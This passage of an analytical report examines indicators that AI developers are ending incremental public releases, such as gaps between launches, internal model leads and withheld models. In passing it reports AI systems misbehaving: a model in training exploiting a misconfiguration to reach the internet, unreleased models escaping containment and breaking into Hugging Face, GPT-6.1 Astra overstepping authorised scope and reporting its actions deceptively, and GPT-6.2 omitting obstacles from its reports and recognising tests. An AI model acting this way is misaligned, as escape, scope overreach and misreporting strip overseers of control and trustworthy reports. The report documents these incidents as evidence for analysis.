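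| Day of alarm | False alarms | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an ending | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 380 | 2.5 | 11.6% | 120 days |
| 120 | 95 | 10 | 34.5% | 60 days |
| 150 | 38 | 25 | 56.8% | 30 days |

The best setting depends on how much work the response takes. A response that prevents a loss is worth making once the chance of an ending exceeds the work the response takes divided by the work it would save. Suppose a security firm would lose 20 days' work if the model never became public. Applying for vetted access takes two days and would prevent the loss, so the firm should apply once the chance passes 10%, as it does at the day-60 alarm. Rebuilding its software around another company's model takes ten days' work, so the firm should wait until the chance passes 50%, as it does only at the day-150 alarm. But if the rebuilding is spread over six weeks, an alarm on day 150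 comes too late. The firm must then either start on weaker evidence or do something smaller in the meantime, such as trying out the other model.

Grabo similarly found that government officials were most receptive to early, tenuous warnings when they could respond with a small step, such as a diplomatic approach, and least receptive when they would have to call up reservists.

False alarms also make people less likely to act on the next warning. Hitler is said to have postponed his attack on Western Europe 29 times. The Dutch learned of nearly every planned date from the deputy chief of German counter-intelligence. He also gave them a week's notice of the real attack on 10 May 1940, but they did not put their forces on alert. The CIA lists fear of crying wolf among the reasons analysts hesitate to warn.

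A false alarm can still be partly useful, though. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that warnings fall on a spectrum from complete failure to full success. If the security firm applied for vetted access on day 60 and the model became public on day 170, the alarm would have been wrong that public releases were ending, but the firm could still have had access to the model for most of the wait.

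## Measuring the time between public launches

If a developer stops releasing better models, the time since its last launch keeps growing. Anyone can count those days, so the gap between launches is a natural first indicator. The number of days that should raise concern depends on how often the developer normally launches.

Epoch AI has measured how quickly new public models overtake old ones across the industry. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to hold the top score between then and June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

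The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times", though it sometimes stayed within one company. For example, GPT-5 took the lead from OpenAI's o3-pro and lost it 61 days later to GPT-5 Pro. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change at the top, and it recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks and models. In its June figures, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.29 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, but in its September figures, Fable 5 was 0.77 points ahead.

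The seven-week median can't show that one company has stopped releasing models, because its rivals would keep taking the lead. If OpenAI had released nothing after GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro would still have taken the lead in November 2025. Each developer therefore needs a separate series of the times between its launches.

### Choosing what to count

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company's dated log of changes to its API, lists five general-purpose models between 3 September and 26 October. OpenAI presented only GPT-6 Astra as its most capable model. If all five counted as launches, the measured time between launches could stay short even if OpenAI stopped improving its best public model.

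This report counts a model if it is generally available and more capable than every model already in the developer's series. Capability is judged by ECI score or, until Epoch AI has one, by the developer's own description. The "Pro" versions that OpenAI sells alongside its standard models don't count separately. GPT-5.1 doesn't count because it scored 149.63, below GPT-5's 150.00.

A model's launch date is the day it became available to the public, whatever the developer calls that stage. On 8 September, OpenAI described GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, as "generally available", but this doesn't count as a public launch because the programme offering it admits only approved organisations. Gemini 3 Pro's preview does count, because Google was already selling access to it through its API.

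Using the date of a restricted release instead of the public launch can change the measured gap by weeks. GPT-5.6 launched publicly 77 days after GPT-5.5, but it went to vetted partners after 64 days. Staged rollouts cause smaller errors. The series below uses the date in OpenAI's log for GPT-6 Astra, 3 September, although some subscribers got the model a day later.

Finally, the series must include the time since the most recent launch. Averages usually leave this gap out because its final length is unknown, but it is the only gap that might not be followed by another launch.

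### OpenAI's launches since GPT-5

| Model | General availability | Days since previous launch | ECI score | Step in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – | 150.00 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 126 | 153.31 | 3.31 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 156.22 | 2.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 156.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 158.67 | 2.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 | 161.06 | 2.39 |
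| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 | – | – |

The scores, and the dates up to GPT-5.6, come from Epoch AI's figures of 1 September, which predate both Astra models. OpenAI's log confirms the July and September launches. The November date comes from TecAdmin (2026), a technology site that compiled that month's releases from the developers' pages.

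The median gap between public launches is 56 days. GPT-6 Astra came out exactly 56 days after the previous launch, but that day Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals.

### An alarm for the longest gap yet

One simple warning sign is that the current gap between launches has become the developer's longest. OpenAI has finished seven gaps and is in its eighth. If its release practice hasn't changed and the gaps are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, each of the eight is equally likely to end up the longest. The current gap therefore has a one in eight chance of causing a false alarm.

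The longest finished gap is 126 days, and the current gap reaches that length on 23 March 2027. The alarm can't sound before then.

An observer who needs an earlier warning can set the alarm at the second-longest gap, 77 days, which the current gap reaches on 2 February. The chance of a false alarm then rises to two in eight, because the alarm goes off if the current gap turns out to be the longest or second longest of the eight. In general, an alarm set at the *k*th-longest of *n* finished gaps has a false alarm rate of *k*/(*n* + 1).

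These results depend heavily on which models the observer counts. GPT-5 Pro, which Epoch AI dates to 7 October 2025, scored 0.29 points above GPT-5. Counting it splits the 126-day gap into gaps of 61 and 65 days, so the longest gap becomes 77 days. A stricter rule would consider all the Pro versions but count only models that beat OpenAI's previous best score. This would exclude GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.65 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, and leave a 133-day gap from 23 April to 3 September.

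| Rule | Finished gaps | Longest | Past false alarms | Current gap reaches the longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard models only | 7 | 126 days | 0 | 23 March 2027 |
| Standard models and GPT-5 Pro | 8 | 77 days | 2 | 2 February 2027 |
| Record scores only, with Pro versions | 7 | 133 days | 2 | 30 March 2027 |

The first rule has given no false alarms only because the longest gap came first. If seven gaps are equally likely to occur in any order, an observer should expect about 1.6 of the gaps after the first to be longer than every earlier gap (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/7).

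An observer should decide now whether to count GPT-5 Pro in the series of launches, because the choice affects how strong a warning sign it would be if OpenAI had launched nothing by 2 February. If GPT-5 Pro is counted, the gap would be about to become the longest in the series, with a one in nine chance of a false alarm. If it isn't counted, the gap would only match the second-longest, and the chance would be one in four. Assuming that an end to incremental public release always produces such a gap, the likelihood ratio is 9 with GPT-5 Pro and 4 without it. A prior chance of 5% that OpenAI has ended these releases would rise to 32% or 17%, respectively.

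Exchangeability is also doubtful because the pace of releases changes. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology site, OpenAI expects its releases to slow because of safety requirements that include safety cases, which demand stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. If releases do slow, record gaps will become more common even though public release continues, and one in eight will be too low an estimate of the chance of a record gap.

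### A cancelled model that left no mark

In late September OpenAI disclosed that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope (Bloomberg, 2026). Yet the time between OpenAI's public launches was not unusual. The gap during which it cancelled the release lasted 75 days, shorter than two of the previous six gaps.

If OpenAI had instead released GPT-6.1 Astra on 29 September, together with GPT-6.1 Sol, the gaps between launches would have been 26 and 49 days, which would also have looked normal. A missing launch therefore shows up in the gaps only if the next launch is also late.

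### Anthropic and Google

By the same rule, Anthropic's series has six gaps between Claude Opus 4.1, on 5 August 2025, and Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026: 55, 56, 73, 70, 42 and 12 days. No Anthropic model scores above Fable 5 in Epoch AI's figures of 1 September, so the alarm would have gone off on 22 August, after 74 days. This would have been a false alarm, because Anthropic later released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July but did not reset the count because it scored 0.89 points below Fable 5, a difference well within Epoch AI's margin of error.

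Google would also have triggered a false alarm that month. Its gaps were 166 days from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, then 93 to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 175 to Gemini 3.7 Flash. The last gap became a record on 5 August 2026, eight days before it ended. Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, had scored 0.18 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it did not reset the count. A rule that ignored such small differences would have prevented both false alarms that August, but it would also let trivial upgrades reset the count.

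In November, all three developers launched new flagships within ten days. TecAdmin lists Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Google also released Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon that month, after Gemini 4 Argon in October. By 1 December, 22 days had passed since Anthropic's flagship launch, 21 since Google's and 14 since OpenAI's.

The companies were still releasing strong models shortly before Axios reported that their staff were debating whether to stop, but these launches don't show what the companies decided afterwards. If all three had ended public release at the end of November, none of their alarms could have sounded before late January 2027.

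### How much better each model is

Launch dates treat GPT-5.4, which scored 0.27 points above GPT-5.3 Codex, the same as a whole new generation. The rise in ECI score at each launch therefore gives a useful second measure. Epoch AI finds that the best public score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which gives an expected step for a gap of any length:

> Expected step = 14 × days since the previous launch ÷ 365

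For the 77 days before GPT-5.6, this comes to 3.0 points, and the actual gain was 2.4. But single gains are too noisy to read much into. For example, Epoch AI's 90% range for GPT-5.4 lies entirely inside its range for GPT-5.3 Codex. The errors matter less over several launches. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, OpenAI's standard models gained 11.06 points in 336 days, or 12 points a year, a little below the industry's trend, which also includes Pro versions and rivals' models.

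A run of small steps would suggest that the public was getting only minor upgrades, and an unusually large one that a developer had skipped the versions in between. Claude Fable 5 scored 4.75 points above Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier. The formula gives about half a point for a gap that long. Most of the improvement arrived at once, although release dates alone make June 2026 look like a month of especially frequent small releases.

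Epoch AI also calculates a range in which the next leading model's score should fall 90% of the time. For 19 November 2026, the range was 164.7 to 174.4. A flagship that scored below the range would be suspiciously weak, but its developer might just be behind its rivals. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 154.61, slightly below the range's lower limit of 154.89. Google then released several better models.

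### Other causes of long gaps

A training pause can lengthen the time between launches. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfiguration in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家 reported that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, so the pause would have ended on 1 October. Bloomberg wrote on 17 November that OpenAI had "only recently" resumed training, so some work may have been paused for longer.

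If the pause delayed GPT-6.2 Astra day for day, the 75-day gap would have been 64 days without the pause. But the interrupted training may have been for a later model, in which case the delay will appear in a gap that hasn't ended yet.

Anthropic's pretraining delay lasted six weeks, and the company said it was unrelated to any safety incidents, according to the Greek site Infocom, which cites TechCrunch. Pretraining comes months before a launch, so this delay could also take months to show up in launch dates. Anthropic's median gap between launches up to Fable 5 was about 56 days. Adding six weeks to a gap of that length would make it about 98 days, longer than any of the six gaps in that period, without any change in the company's release policy.

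Model names cause a different kind of error. Google replaced its Pro and Flash labels with Carbon, Argon, Neon and Hydrogen, so an observer waiting for "Gemini 4 Pro" would never see it released. OpenAI updates the model behind the API name "chat-latest" without changing the version number, as it did in June, August and October. Customers may therefore get a better model on a day with no launch in the series.

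A shortage of chips can also delay a model's release, because a developer needs far more computing power to serve millions of customers than to serve its own staff. According to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*, an OpenAI spokesperson described Astra as a very large model and gave computing capacity as one reason for its staged rollout. Even subscribers paying $100 a month got only 50 Astra messages a week in the ordinary chat window. A company short of computing power might release a smaller model first and delay the large one, even though it has no objection to releasing it.

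### Launch gaps against the five tests

Under the first counting rule, a record gap has a likelihood ratio of 8 if every ending produces one. That ratio would raise a 5% chance of an ending to 30%. But only a complete stop in public launches is certain to produce a record gap. A developer that kept its best model private and launched slightly better public ones every two months would never produce one, although it could meet the standard definition of an ending. If half of all endings took that form, the ratio would fall to 4. Training pauses and chip shortages would lower it further.

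If OpenAI confirmed a better model on the day of its latest launch, an alarm 126 days after the launch would give 54 days' warning of an ending under the standard definition, and an alarm at 77 days would give 103. Each day between the launch and a later confirmation would add a day of warning.

Outsiders can see a model's launch date immediately, but measuring how much more capable it is than the previous release takes longer, because Epoch AI doesn't score a model until it has results from at least four benchmarks.

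A company could easily keep the time between launches looking normal by selling small upgrades under new version numbers. Making the size of each upgrade look normal too would be harder, because the company would have to give the public real improvements.

Gaps between launches at different developers are correlated. The false alarms at Google and Anthropic in August 2026 would have come 17 days apart, and the three flagships in November came out almost together. If each developer had a one in eight chance of a false alarm and the three were independent, the chance of at least one would be 33%. But the developers share rivals, governments and chip supplies, which makes several alarms at once more likely than they would be if the developers were independent.

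## Measuring how far internal models are ahead of public ones

Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview since 24 February 2026 when the company released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public on 16 April and Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, after gaps of 70 and 42 days. Both improved on earlier public models but were less capable overall than Mythos Preview. The time between launches alone did not reveal that Anthropic was using a stronger model internally.

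A developer's internal lead can grow even while its public launches stay regular, if each model takes a little longer to reach the public. Suppose a developer starts using a new model internally every 56 days. It releases the first model after 42 days of internal use, and holds each later model 14 days longer than the one before. Public launches then come 70 days apart, but the sixth model reaches the public 112 days after staff first used it. If the internal models improve by 14 ECI points a year, each launch adds 2.1 points, while the trend predicts 2.7 for a 70-day gap. That difference is too small to stand out in a single launch.

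The lead also grows if internal progress speeds up while the delay stays the same. A 42-day delay produces a lead of 1.6 points when models improve by 14 points a year, and 3.2 points when they improve by 28.

To estimate the lead, an outsider needs the day a developer's staff began using a model and the day the public got one at least as good. The time between them is the lag, which converts into ECI points in the same way as a gap between launches. If the public still has no equivalent, the time from the first date to today is the minimum lag.

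### Where internal dates come from

System cards are the best source, but they are published late. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a date for Mythos Preview's first internal use, which is credible because the company had no obvious reason to invent it. But that date is for an early version, and most of the card's test results come from a different version, so outsiders know when the lead began but not how large it was then.

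Risk reports can confirm that an internal model exists, but a model's absence from a report is only weak evidence that it doesn't. The most capable model in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was Claude Opus 4.6, although Mythos Preview entered internal use that month.

An incident report shows that a model existed by the date of the incident. In July 2026, for example, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a controlled environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such a date is fairly trustworthy because the victim can confirm it, but outsiders get one only when something goes wrong. The model may also be an experimental one that the developer never meant to sell.

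A scientific result credited to an unreleased model shows that the model existed by the time the result was published and could do at least one difficult thing. The work may have been done weeks or months earlier.

Staff accounts provide the broadest evidence but are the hardest to check. According to Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine summarising the Axios interviews, employees described upcoming OpenAI and Anthropic models as better at mathematics, science and AI research than anything yet released. These employees are well placed to know, but the 
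article gives no start dates or scores, and several of the employees may have been describing the same model.

### The 105 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. Claude Fable 5 became generally available on 9 June, 63 days after that, for a total lag of 105 days. At 14 to 15 ECI points a year, that lag equals about 4 points.

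The public waited 105 days for a model at least as good as Mythos Preview. Fable 5 is a newer model, so this figure doesn't measure how long Anthropic kept a single model to itself. Fable 5's own lag was probably shorter, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions only "extensive internal use" before release, without a starting date.

Fable 5 appears to have been good enough to end the wait. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which adds many unpublished benchmarks, Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model, scored 161.29, and the best snapshot of Mythos Preview scored 158.91. The 95% ranges for the two scores overlap heavily, and Anthropic warns that neither is directly comparable with Epoch AI's public scores. But a security firm without vetted access was still waiting after 9 June, because Fable 5 hands cybersecurity requests over to Opus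 4.8.

The 4-point estimate can be roughly checked against the models Anthropic had on 8 June. Its best internal model was Mythos 5, and the best one on sale was Opus 4.8. Epoch AI later scored Fable 5 at 4.75 points above Opus 4.8, so the true lead that day was probably a little larger than the estimate. The match is partly luck, because two sources of error could have offset each other or added up. First, the conversion assumes that internal models improve at the same rate as public ones, but Mythos Preview was a jump above Anthropic's earlier trend. Second, staff had moved on to a better model by June, so the lead on 8 June was no longer the one that began in February.

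### GPT-4 and OpenAI's 2026 models

GPT-4's six months inside OpenAI are the best-known earlier case. For OpenAI's 2026 models, the public dates support only minimum lags.

| Internal model | Staff were using it | Public equivalent | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months before launch | GPT-4, March 2023 | About 180 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | From 24 February 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 105 days |
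| GPT-5.6 | By 26 June 2026 | GPT-5.6, 9 July 2026 | At least 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Start unknown | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Start unknown | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | Unknown |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announces the model's general availability, mentions an earlier limited preview. OpenAI therefore had GPT-5.6 for at least the length of that preview before making it generally available, and its staff presumably had the model before the preview began.

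OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development by several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. We can't tell from this delay how far internal models were ahead of public ones, since staff may have had to wait too. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2, it wrote that many employees used the Sol version as their default model, so they must have had it for some time. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi summarises the system card's section on internal deployment as confirming that OpenAI used the models internally, under controls similar to those for customers, but he doesn't give a start date.

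The fall from 180 days to 105 does not show that leads are shrinking, because the two figures come from different companies more than three years apart. A day of lag also corresponded to less progress in 2023, when no model overtook GPT-4, than in 2026, when OpenAI alone released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 during the 105 days. The rate of 14 points a year doesn't apply to the earlier period, so it can't be used to convert GPT-4's lag into points.

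### Results from models the public cannot use

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

The following month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had produced the proof with the help of a research version of Claude. According to Exame, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, said they had formally verified it. thezvi more cautiously called it a "claimed" Lean proof.

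The proof is correct if the verification holds and the formal statement in Lean matches the hypothesis. Even then, it would be unclear how much of the work Claude did and how much Alpöge did. A "research version" might be an existing model with special tools or a very large amount of computing power, in which case the internal lead would be smaller than the result suggests.

Even a company's own staff can misjudge how much a model contributed to research. In the first weeks of Mythos Preview's internal use at Anthropic, people claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution turned out to be real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Outsiders don't have the full records that the staff had, so they should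 be careful with press reports of such contributions.

Better evidence would come from giving the same problems to successive models. OpenAI did something similar by giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the important results began when the company upgraded to one particular model. This suggests a real jump, but companies choose which successes to publish. An outsider would also need to know how often the new model failed and how public models did with the same computing budget.

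### What OpenAI's perplexity figures show

Pachocki described that upgrade in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026. Its chart of the company's models since GPT-3.5 includes one the public cannot use and gives outsiders their first continuous view of OpenAI's progress in pretraining.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a chunk of text that is often a word or part of one. The measure then depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, averaged over *N* tokens:

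> Log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × sum of ln(probability given to each actual token)

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would score 0. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its figures convert to typical probabilities (geometric means) as follows.

| Point in OpenAI's series | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
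|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small changes in prediction score can accompany large changes in ability. Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, so an outsider can't predict what a future model that scores 0.70 will be able to do.

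thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the scores barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. They start to improve again with GPT-5.3. There is a large gain by GPT-6.2, then a further gap to OpenAI's next internal model. OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation.

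The last gap is direct evidence of an internal lead, and OpenAI disclosed it within days of launching GPT-6.2. But it can't be converted into days or ECI points. The chart is flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's products improved greatly over those years, mainly through training after pretraining and through reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering. Perplexity doesn't measure gains from reasoning, so a company could build a large lead of that kind without any change in the chart. Equal gaps on the chart may also represent unequal leads. Text is never fully predictable, so perplexity has an unknown lowest possible score. As models approach it, OpenAI expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence.

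Outsiders also can't check the figures. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI computed them on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training. Infocom notes that third parties can't repeat the test because the code is private. thezvi adds that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which thezvi doubts but does not rule out.

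One possible source of error is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, each with a total loss of 300 nats. If the first model's tokenizer cuts the file into 300 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.0. If the second's cuts it into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.2. Dividing the loss by the file's length in bytes instead gives both models 0.3 nats, or 0.43 bits, per byte.

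The same problem affects comparisons between companies, which also train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts. A developer that trained on more code would probably do better on OpenAI's test without being better at anything else.

Microsoft has shown that a fair comparison is possible under special conditions. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and got 0.819, which it described as close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer. However, Microsoft tested only its own model, so the result does not verify OpenAI's scores for OpenAI's models.

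### How much warning a growing lead gives

Every developer has some internal lead, so having one is not evidence that a developer is ending incremental public releases. A long lag also seems to be weak evidence. The only two well-dated lags both exceed 100 days, and both companies went on releasing models. From these two cases, the rule of succession gives a 75% chance that the next lag at a developer that continues releasing models will also exceed 100 days. Even if every ending produced a lag that long, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.33, and seeing one would raise a 5% chance of an ending to 6.6%.

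That probably undervalues the indicator, since short lags attract less attention and so are less likely to be recorded. If only 30% of models at continuing developers had lags of over 100 days, the ratio could be as high as 3.3, which would raise the chance to 15%. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer to the truth.

The lead time could be useful if developers promptly disclosed when internal use began. Under the standard definition, a model on the Mythos Preview timetable would count as an ending 222 days after internal use began, because Anthropic confirmed the model on day 42 and the definition allows another 180 days. An alarm on day 105 would give 117 days' warning. However, outsiders could not have started counting until the announcement on day 42, and if the system card had not said when internal use began, they would have had to count from the announcement.

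The main weakness is therefore that outsiders depend on what developers disclose. A developer can leave out the starting date, count a later version as the first one, or omit its strongest model from a chart. A company that wants to impress investors might instead exaggerate its lead by advertising an unreleased model based on a few unusual successes. Machine-checked proofs are hard to fake, and publishing perplexity scores has a downside for a company because rivals learn where it stands, but the company can still choose which results to publish.

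OpenAI's manuscripts, the next model on its perplexity chart and the systems its staff described to Axios may also come from the same model or closely related ones, so treating them as three independent signs would exaggerate the lead. None of them establishes whether the model is more capable overall than GPT-6.2 Astra, which the standard definition requires the developer to confirm. But the lead is fairly independent of the time between launches, and measuring it can reveal an end to incremental releases that regular product launches would hide.

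### Proposals to open internal models to outsiders

The simplest remedy would be for developers to regularly publish a measure of their internal models. OpenAI wants companies to share perplexity figures as a basis for common limits on development. thezvi calls on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs too, and argues that the figures needn't be comparable between companies at first, because the most useful information is how much each company's models change from one to the next. Someone tracking how far internal models are ahead of public ones needs the same information. Anthropic may have to wait, because it recently listed its shares and is in a legally restricted "quiet period" until 14 December.

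*Beware delaying public deployment* says the best policy would be to release models that can fully or nearly automate AI research to the public before using them for that research inside the company. The company would then have no internal lead in the use that worries the author most. One objection is that a company learns about a model's alignment by using it internally. The author gives this some weight but would rather see evidence of its alignment from lower-stakes settings first. The policy would also be hard to follow with a model that criminals could use to do serious harm.

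Another proposal, called internal model transparency, would require a developer to offer researchers at rival companies any model that its own staff use. Companies would have less reason to rush to build an excellent research assistant, because they could not use it to outpace everyone else. Outside experts could also find faults that the developer had missed. In the short term, however, lagging companies would catch up and overall progress might accelerate. The rule would need to stop developers from serving rivals a weakened version or charging prohibitive prices, and inspectors would have to check which models the staff were really using. Even if the rule worked, rivals would know the size of the lead, but the public would still have no access to the model.

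## Models announced but withheld, and what became of them

Since GPT-2 in 2019, developers have repeatedly announced models they were not yet willing to release. Some of these models, or successors at least as good, reached the public within weeks. Others took more than a year or never came out. Eleven cases give a rough base rate for these outcomes.

Flagship models alone would give too few cases, so the eleven include image, voice and research models, and one is from Meta. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI restricted for 13 days at the US government's request, is not included.

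### Claude Mythos Preview

The public first heard of Claude Mythos Preview about two weeks before the official announcement, when a misconfigured content management system at Anthropic exposed a blog post that called the model "a step change" in performance, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 with a 244-page system card. The company said it was withholding the model mainly because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, which would help attackers as much as defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives examples. The model found a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five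 million times without detecting the flaw.

Anthropic gave outsiders access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The programme started with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. On AWS, access was limited to an approved list of organisations, which AWS staff would contact, according to *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

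Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy "Mythos-class models at scale". It hoped to get there by adding new safeguards to an upcoming Opus model, which posed less risk, and improving them before using them on anything as capable as Mythos Preview.

On 28 May, Anthropic reported "swift progress" on safeguards and planned to offer Mythos-level models to all customers within weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On 2 June, it invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing, subject to security requirements (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also expected many rivals to have similar models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. If that was right, withholding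 Mythos Preview could only give defenders more time.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that general access would need "highly robust safeguards" and that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had yet built them. A week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone.

Anthropic may not have found a way in those seven days to block attackers without also blocking defenders. It released Fable 5 by accepting that the model would block some of both. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate work would be passed to the weaker model too.

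Anthropic kept to its April statement and never made Mythos Preview generally available, but the public got a model at least as good 63 days after that statement. The Glasswing partners moved to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. A US government directive later suspended access to both new models. In October, Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three tiers of access for security professionals, who apply for the level that suits their work.

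### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what the user had authorised or for how it reported its work to the user, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model would push ahead with a task without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Reece (2026) in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and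 the Journal found that it behaved more deceptively than GPT-6 Astra, according to Rai.

According to Jain, training a model to stop and ask whenever its authority is unclear may also make it give up too easily when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models but was apparently worse at stopping when it should.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played the decision down. He told CNBC that the model was slightly worse on some safety evaluations and that cancelling it was more a matter of extra caution, according to the Greek site Reporter.gr. He said that this particular model posed no big, frightening risk, that OpenAI had held models back before, and that pacing development did not mean the company wanted to stop building better models. This fits what he had told Axios earlier that month, that he expected progress on safety to set the company's pace from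 then on (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026).

Altman had an obvious commercial reason to sound relaxed, since his customers were about to gather at the conference. But Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson also said on the day of the cancellation that more models would come out soon. This proved right, as GPT-6.2 Astra became generally available 50 days later, on 17 November.

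The new model had a fault similar to one of the two that led to GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation. Its system card, which thezvi quotes, states that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI said it was investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

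The problem may have been much smaller in GPT-6.2, OpenAI may have cared more about scope than about reporting, or it may have lowered its bar after two months without a new flagship. Jain's statement included no scores, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes a comparison of test results less reliable. A similar fault did not prevent the November launch, so an observer in September could not have used the stated reason to predict how long customers would wait.

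### The other nine cases

GPT-2 is the oldest case, and the only one of the older cases that involves a general-purpose language model. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 and released the largest version 264 days later, on 5 November.

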